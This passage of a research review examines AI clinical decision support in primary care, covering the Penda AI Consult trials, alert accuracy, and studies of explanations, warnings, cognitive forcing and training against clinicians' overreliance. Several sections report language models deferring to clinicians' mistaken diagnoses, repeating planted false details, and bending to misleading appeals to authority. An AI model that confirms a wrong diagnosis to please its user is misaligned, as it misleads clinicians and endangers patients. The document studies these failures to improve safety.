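The clinician can leave the plan unchanged after any of them. Penda found that timing mattered a lot. In early tests, the review ran when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward.

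From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Independent physicians graded the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used it. In the main study period, visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the graders found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and a treatment error in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

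Those results came from the last seven weeks. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Clinicians left red alerts unresolved almost as often as the comparison group, for whom the software recorded alerts without showing them. Penda then made the tool faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20%, while in the comparison group it stayed near 40%.

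So a challenge that clinicians ignored did little good, and managers had to work to get them to respond. Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts is risky because it rewards them for turning red lights green even when the alert is wrong. By the end of the study, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates of visits left in red had none. Clinicians were sometimes right to leave an alert red. One complained that the software still flagged injections after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could keep nothing down.

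The study has other weaknesses. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded it and took part in the analysis. The graders read only the notes, and the tool led clinicians to write longer ones, with a median of about 600 characters by the end compared with 490 without it. Some of the improvement may therefore be better documentation of the same care. The graders agreed only modestly about which visits contained an error.

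Visits also took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. By the study's estimate, using the tool in about 18 visits prevents one diagnostic error. At 3.4 extra minutes a visit, that is roughly an hour of clinicians' time per diagnostic error prevented, although the tool also prevented errors in treatment and history-taking during the same visits.

One of Penda's reports of possible patient harm resembles the embolism case. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died after seeing a clinician who did not have the tool. In shadow mode, the software had raised several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. Nobody can know whether a visible alert would have changed the outcome. An infant with low oxygen also died. That clinician had the tool, but it was early in the rollout and the red alerts may not have appeared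 on the screen. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

### Did patients recover better?

Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how patients felt about a week later. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Only about 40% of patients answered.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then examined patients' outcomes directly. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not.

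After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is compatible with no effect. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That description does not show that the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool and that the decrease appears only after adjustment.

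Treatment failure was too rare for a trial of this size to detect a modest benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told NPR that detecting one would take about 139,000 patients. But the result makes a large benefit unlikely.

The notes improved again. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to consider the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But the researchers found no clear improvement in the specific decisions they checked, such as whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly. Better diagnoses may have prevented harm too rare or too slow to show up in 14 days, or the notes may have improved more than the care did.

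The extra time largely disappeared, as the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The model cost about four US cents per patient, less than the 15 cents the tool appeared to save on antibiotics.

### How often is an alert justified?

Penda's designers ran into alert fatigue during testing. When they set the threshold for red alerts too low, alerts about missing details of the patient's history appeared constantly. The details were reasonable to ask for, but collecting them all would have changed how the clinics worked, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. A programming fault also created a loop in which acknowledging one red alert could trigger another.

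Even a well-made critic will often be wrong if the clinician seldom is. Suppose, for illustration, that an alert appears in 80% of visits in which the clinician has made an error and in 10% of visits in which the clinician has not. If *e* is the clinician's error rate, then:

share of alerts that are justified = 0.8*e* / [0.8*e* + 0.1(1 − *e*)]

The table shows what happens in 1,000 visits. The last column assumes that the clinician spends two minutes on every alert.

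| Clinician's error rate | Justified alerts | Unjustified alerts | Share justified | Minutes spent per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 320 | 60 | 84% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 4.3 |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 6.8 |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 14.3 |

The software is equally good in every row, but its alerts will usually be right for a trainee who errs in 40% of visits and wrong six times out of seven for a specialist who errs in 2%. To keep half of the alerts justified for a clinician who errs in 5% of visits, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 4%, and a stricter threshold usually also misses more real errors. A devil's advocate that objects to every diagnosis does worse still, because its objections are justified only as often as the clinician errs.

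This limits how far the Penda results apply elsewhere. Graders found errors in a third of the clinics' diagnoses and more than half of their treatment plans, which puts the clinics near the top of the table. If a hospital with fewer errors used the same tool, a larger share of its alerts would be unjustified.

A system that challenges clinicians can also become less useful as they learn from it. In the Penda study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. Some clinicians may only have learned to write notes that don't trigger alerts, but if they are making fewer errors, a larger share of the remaining alerts will be false. An alert threshold that suited the first month may therefore be too sensitive a year later.

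Some alerts are useful even if they are justified less than half the time. One true warning about an embolism is worth many false ones if the clinician can check by examining the patient's calf. The two-minute figure matters more when the check is a CT scan, which costs money and exposes the patient to radiation.

### Overriding a good alert

Clinicians at Penda often rejected advice that experts thought they should have taken. In the randomised trial, a panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. It rated 42 somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate, and 40 neutral. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response justified in only 284 cases.

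The alerts look much better in those reviews than when they are compared with actual errors. In the earlier study, graders found a diagnostic error in only 46% of visits whose last diagnosis check was red. The figures can both be right, because an alert about a missing temperature is appropriate even when the diagnosis is correct. Some red lights also remained because the clinician had read the alert and had good reason to disagree.

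An override rate alone can't separate such reasonable dismissals from careless ones. The trial's panel judged each response individually, which is slow but gives a much better idea of whether clinicians are ignoring the software or using their judgement.

### What does a green tick mean?

When a tool interrupts only if it finds a problem, clinicians also interpret the absence of an alert. Penda added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen kept waiting for a possible alert. The tick ended the waiting, but it also gave them a sign of agreement. Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri told NPR that she valued the "second thumbs-up or thumbs-down".

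The graders' findings show how much the colours were worth.

| Last colour for that category | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in tests ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colours separated riskier visits from safer ones for diagnosis and treatment, but not for tests. Even with a green tick, a fifth of diagnoses and a third of treatment plans contained an error. The result for tests is discouraging for cases like that of the woman with the clot, whose physician's main mistake was failing to order a scan. The graders often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the colours may be somewhat more informative than the table suggests.

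A green tick from AI Consult on "pneumonia" could be another false confirmation, because the tool reviews the diagnosis after the clinician has entered it and runs on GPT-4o, one of the models that deferred most readily to clinicians' opinions in the experiments. Its instructions differ from those used in the experiments. They ask it to look for problems and give it examples of serious ones, which may make it less deferential. Neither Penda study measured how often AI Consult accepted a diagnosis it would not have reached on its own.

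The yellow alert that Njeri described to NPR worked better. She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, but the software prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The alert pointed to a finding that the cold might not explain and prompted an examination that produced new evidence, without needing to name the disease.

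Two changes would make the absence of an alert less misleading. Penda could replace the green tick with the words "check complete", which would tell clinicians to stop waiting without endorsing the diagnosis. It could also do the two-run comparison in shadow mode and count how many green ticks turn yellow or red when the model has to judge the findings alone.

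## Do training, explanations and warnings reduce overreliance?

Hospitals can rarely redesign the software they buy, so most attempts to curb overreliance focus on changing clinicians' behavior. Researchers have tested explanations, warnings, enforced pauses and training, with mixed results. Several of the experiments can't show whether clinicians became better at judging advice or only more reluctant to take it.

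### Better judgement or more reluctance?

Suppose clinicians accept 90% of a system's right advice and 60% of its wrong advice, and a warning cuts the second figure to 40%. Whether that is a success depends on what happens to the first figure. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Its usual measure of the first is:

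d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Before the warning, d′ is about 1.03. If the warning only makes clinicians more reluctant to accept advice, d′ stays the same and they will accept about 78% of right advice instead of 90%. If they still accept 90% of right advice, d′ rises to about 1.53, which means they have become better at telling right advice from wrong.

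The difference matters most when the system is accurate. In 1,000 cases with 10% wrong advice, clinicians who only became more reluctant to accept advice would accept 20 fewer wrong suggestions and more than 100 fewer right ones. Tests of any remedy therefore need to report results separately for right and wrong advice, as RAIR and RSR do for cases where the clinician and the system initially disagree.

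### Explanations

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians who can see why software chose a diagnosis notice when the reasons are bad. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The study used nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. Clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's condition.

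The clinicians assessed two cases without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They assessed six more with a model's ratings, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

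| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmap (95% confidence interval) | Change with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy clinicians lost with the biased model (−2.7 to 7.2), which could be chance. The gap between clinicians' accuracy with the standard model and with the biased one was 14.2 points without heatmaps and 13.5 with them, so there is little sign that heatmaps helped clinicians tell good advice from bad.

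A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not why. When a biased model had relied on age, the heatmap highlighted features such as low bone density, and the clinician had to work out that these were irrelevant to pneumonia. For the woman with the clot, the heatmap would highlight the hazy patch, where a careful radiologist would also look, even though the label was wrong.

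Later studies of explanations have had mixed results. A review by Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, while in two others they reduced trust in wrong advice. The review counted anything that a study's researchers called an explanation, from heatmaps to text, which may account for some of the variation in results.

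The format of a written explanation also affects clinicians' accuracy. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

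In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists accepted more of GPT-4's correct diagnoses when it gave step-by-step reasoning, but they rejected no more of its wrong ones. When GPT-4 was right, they agreed with it in 91% to 94% of assessments with the reasoning and 81% to 90% with the diagnosis alone. When it was wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis in about 30% of assessments with the reasoning and 25% to 31% without it. These results support a narrower claim than the study's conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians to spot the model's errors.

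Some of the 7.2-point advantage may also reflect better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It was not significant in the cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, but that analysis leaves out the cases in which the format changed the advice.

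When the advice was wrong, radiologists did worst with the list of five, giving its wrong first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of assessments. The comparison is loose because GPT-4 made its mistakes on partly different cases in each format. Spitzer and colleagues plausibly suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians may stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. If the software gave the woman's physician five chest infections, the physician might be less likely to consider a clot than if it gave only one.

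The effect of an explanation also depends on how much the reader already knows. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment with an AI dermatology tool and nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians. Language-model explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation, but medical students deferred more. The physicians also deferred more when they saw the explanation before forming their own view.

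### Warnings and confidence signals

The best test of warnings is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 randomised trial. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could open ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a traffic light for each recommendation.

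Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) set the colour by rating their confidence in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (1.4 to 13.9) on diagnostic reasoning. The trial did not test the two cues separately, so either could have produced the gain.

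That headline figure also pools the sound and flawed recommendations, so it can't show whether physicians lost trust in correct advice. They may have scored 15.2 points higher on the flawed cases and the same on the sound ones. They may equally have gained 20 points on the flawed cases and lost 4.8 on the sound ones, since both patterns average 7.6. Under the second pattern, the net effect in ordinary use would depend on *w*, the share of advice that is wrong:

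net effect = 20*w* − 4.8(1 − *w*)

The net effect of the warnings is negative whenever less than about 19% of the advice is wrong. CORA, the dermatology assistant, was wrong 12.5% of the time. At that error rate, the same warnings would lower physicians' scores by 1.7 points on average.

The traffic light could plausibly help clinicians tell sound advice from unsound, because it varies from case to case, unlike a banner that reads "AI can make mistakes". But green requires complete confidence from all three models, so much sound advice will probably appear in orange, which the designers chose to call for continued vigilance. The planted errors may also have made the light look better than it would be in practice, because a model can probably recognise an inserted mistake more easily than one it would have made itself. GPT-5.1 helped to rate recommendations that ChatGPT-5.1 had generated.

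One study in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that showing clinicians how certain the AI was improved their diagnoses overall, but that they did worse when the AI appeared highly certain. Another found that clinicians agreed with AI advice more often when it was phrased as an instruction than as a neutral description. Neutral wording is easy to adopt, although a lower agreement rate doesn't show better judgement. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, additional information had no significant effect on physicians' confidence in their decisions or on how effective they thought the decision support was.

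### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting quick, intuitive judgement at the moment of decision so that the person has to reason analytically. Clinicians used such methods before AI advice, such as checklists, diagnostic time-outs and instructions to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

Their analysis covered 199 people, recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The researchers tried three kinds of forcing, in which participants had to click to see the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then revise it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation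 immediately, and some had no AI.

| Picking the high-carbohydrate ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people who saw wrong advice still did much worse than people with no AI. The results also suggest that forcing made people less likely to follow correct advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a 19-point gain on those should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points, but it rose by only one. Accuracy on the other meals must therefore have fallen, from about 72% to 67%.

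Even so, participants seem to have become somewhat better at judging the advice, not just more reluctant to accept it. They accepted 67% of the correct advice, whereas extra reluctance alone would have lowered this to about 57%, according to a rough estimate using the signal detection formula and published averages. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly.

The designs that most reduced overreliance were the least popular with participants. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more on the full task of choosing both ingredients. A hospital would therefore have to impose something staff dislike, and those who least enjoy demanding mental work would benefit least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, warns that too much interruption can worsen performance.

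A newer clinical test, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students were asked to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first block of ten recordings to 60% in the second, 50% in the third and zero in the last. Half the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and the rest saw its answer first.

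Answering before seeing the AI's answer brought no overall benefit. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, participants who had to answer first rejected its advice, and so were right, 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer first. The answer-first group's initial classifications were no less accurate at the end of the session than at the start, so those participants would have done better to ignore the AI.

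Participants seem to have doubted themselves rather than the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and participants' confidence in their initial answers fell over the session although the answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants questioned their own judgement because they believed the AI was accurate. Committing to an answer first may have made this worse, because a supposedly superior system then explicitly contradicted them with every wrong output.

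A drop to zero accuracy within 40 recordings is an extreme test. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, which may have contributed to the result. But the physicians who used CORA, a much better assistant, also answered first, and they still gave up about a third of the correct answers it contradicted.

### Training

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of the clinicians in the respiratory failure study were unaware that an AI system could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. The main trials cannot show whether training would remedy this lack of awareness, because every participant had already been trained.

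The 14-point loss in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* shows that physicians were still vulnerable to flawed recommendations after a 20-hour course in AI literacy. It doesn't show how much the course helped, because untrained physicians might have lost 25 points or the same 14. The nudge trial can't show the effect of training either, because it required all participants to have at least 10 hours of it, including practice in evaluating a model's output. It measured what warnings add to training.

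A direct test would randomly assign physicians to take the course now or later, then give some of each group sound advice and the rest flawed advice. The course would have improved physicians' judgement if those who had taken it did better with flawed advice and equally well with sound advice. If they instead gained six points with flawed advice but lost six with sound advice, the course would mostly have made them more suspicious of all advice.

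The observational evidence can't settle whether training reduces overreliance. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, a survey of nurses at one Romanian hospital, found that those who knew more about AI law were much more likely to use a warning system according to procedure. Training attendance predicted such use less strongly once the researchers adjusted for that knowledge. Conscientious nurses may be more likely both to learn the rules and to follow them.

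Jackson and colleagues found little support for training either. In one study, an educational intervention did not change clinicians' trust in AI, and in two others, knowing more about AI had no effect on decisions or made them worse. Familiarity could even increase reliance. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* reports that physicians with more prior exposure to AI were more confident in their decisions and thought better of decision support. In older experiments on flight crews, training did reduce commission errors, but it left omission errors unchanged.

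### What predicts reliance more consistently

Jackson and colleagues found two factors with consistent effects in their 45 studies. Clinicians' existing attitudes to AI predicted how readily they accepted its advice in 10 of 11 studies, and wrong advice lowered their performance in 9 of 10. None of the studies tested how those attitudes affected performance, so they don't show which attitude leads to better decisions.

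Even the finding on attitudes has exceptions. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, whatever they thought of AI in general or of this system's reliability.

Expertise has a less consistent effect. Nine studies in the review found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. Experts accepted advice less often in five of the ten studies that examined this, and two studies found them less likely to follow wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues argue that experts' greater caution is appropriate on the whole, because they have less to gain from help. But individual experts often still couldn't tell which recommendations were wrong.

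No study in the review gave clinicians feedback on their performance, and only one followed them over time. Feedback is worth testing because it could directly address learned carelessness. A monthly list of cases in which a physician accepted advice that proved wrong or rejected advice that proved right would give them experience they don't get from uneventful shifts.

### When the software repeats the clinician's mistake

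All these measures are meant to influence whether a clinician accepts the software's advice. But if a physician enters an incorrect diagnosis of pneumonia and the software returns the same diagnosis, it stays pneumonia whether the physician accepts the advice or rejects it and goes back to their own view. A physician who could always tell right advice from wrong would notice the error, but the measures do little to help them do so in this case.

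An **explanation** would cite the fever, the cough and the hazy patch, which the physician has already used to reach the same conclusion.

A **traffic light** may turn green for the wrong reason if the models that set its colour also receive the physician's note, because they can defer to the note as the assistant did. In a test described in RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, prompts with a misleading appeal to authority lowered models' average accuracy on text-only questions from 84.8% to 63.7%. Averaging the outputs of several models would not remove an error that they all took from the same note.

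Having people answer before they see the AI's answer does little if the two answers match. Buçinca and colleagues expected it to work mainly when the AI disagreed, because people would want to know why. They expected a delay to help because people would form a hypothesis while they waited, then check whether the AI's explanation supported it. In the woman's case, the explanation would support her physician's hypothesis.

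**Training** physicians to be sceptical of AI output gives them no particular reason to doubt their own diagnoses, and it does not change the model. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an experiment in which researchers put one false detail into each of 300 clinical cases. Six language models elaborated on the false detail in 66% of their outputs on average, and in 44% with a prompt meant to prevent this.

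The older medical form of cognitive forcing might help the woman more. If the record system required the physician to name a second diagnosis and a finding that pneumonia does not explain, the physician might consider her swollen calf regardless of what the assistant had returned. This would target the physician's error but leave the software just as deferential. Neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Schlicker and colleagues tested this form.
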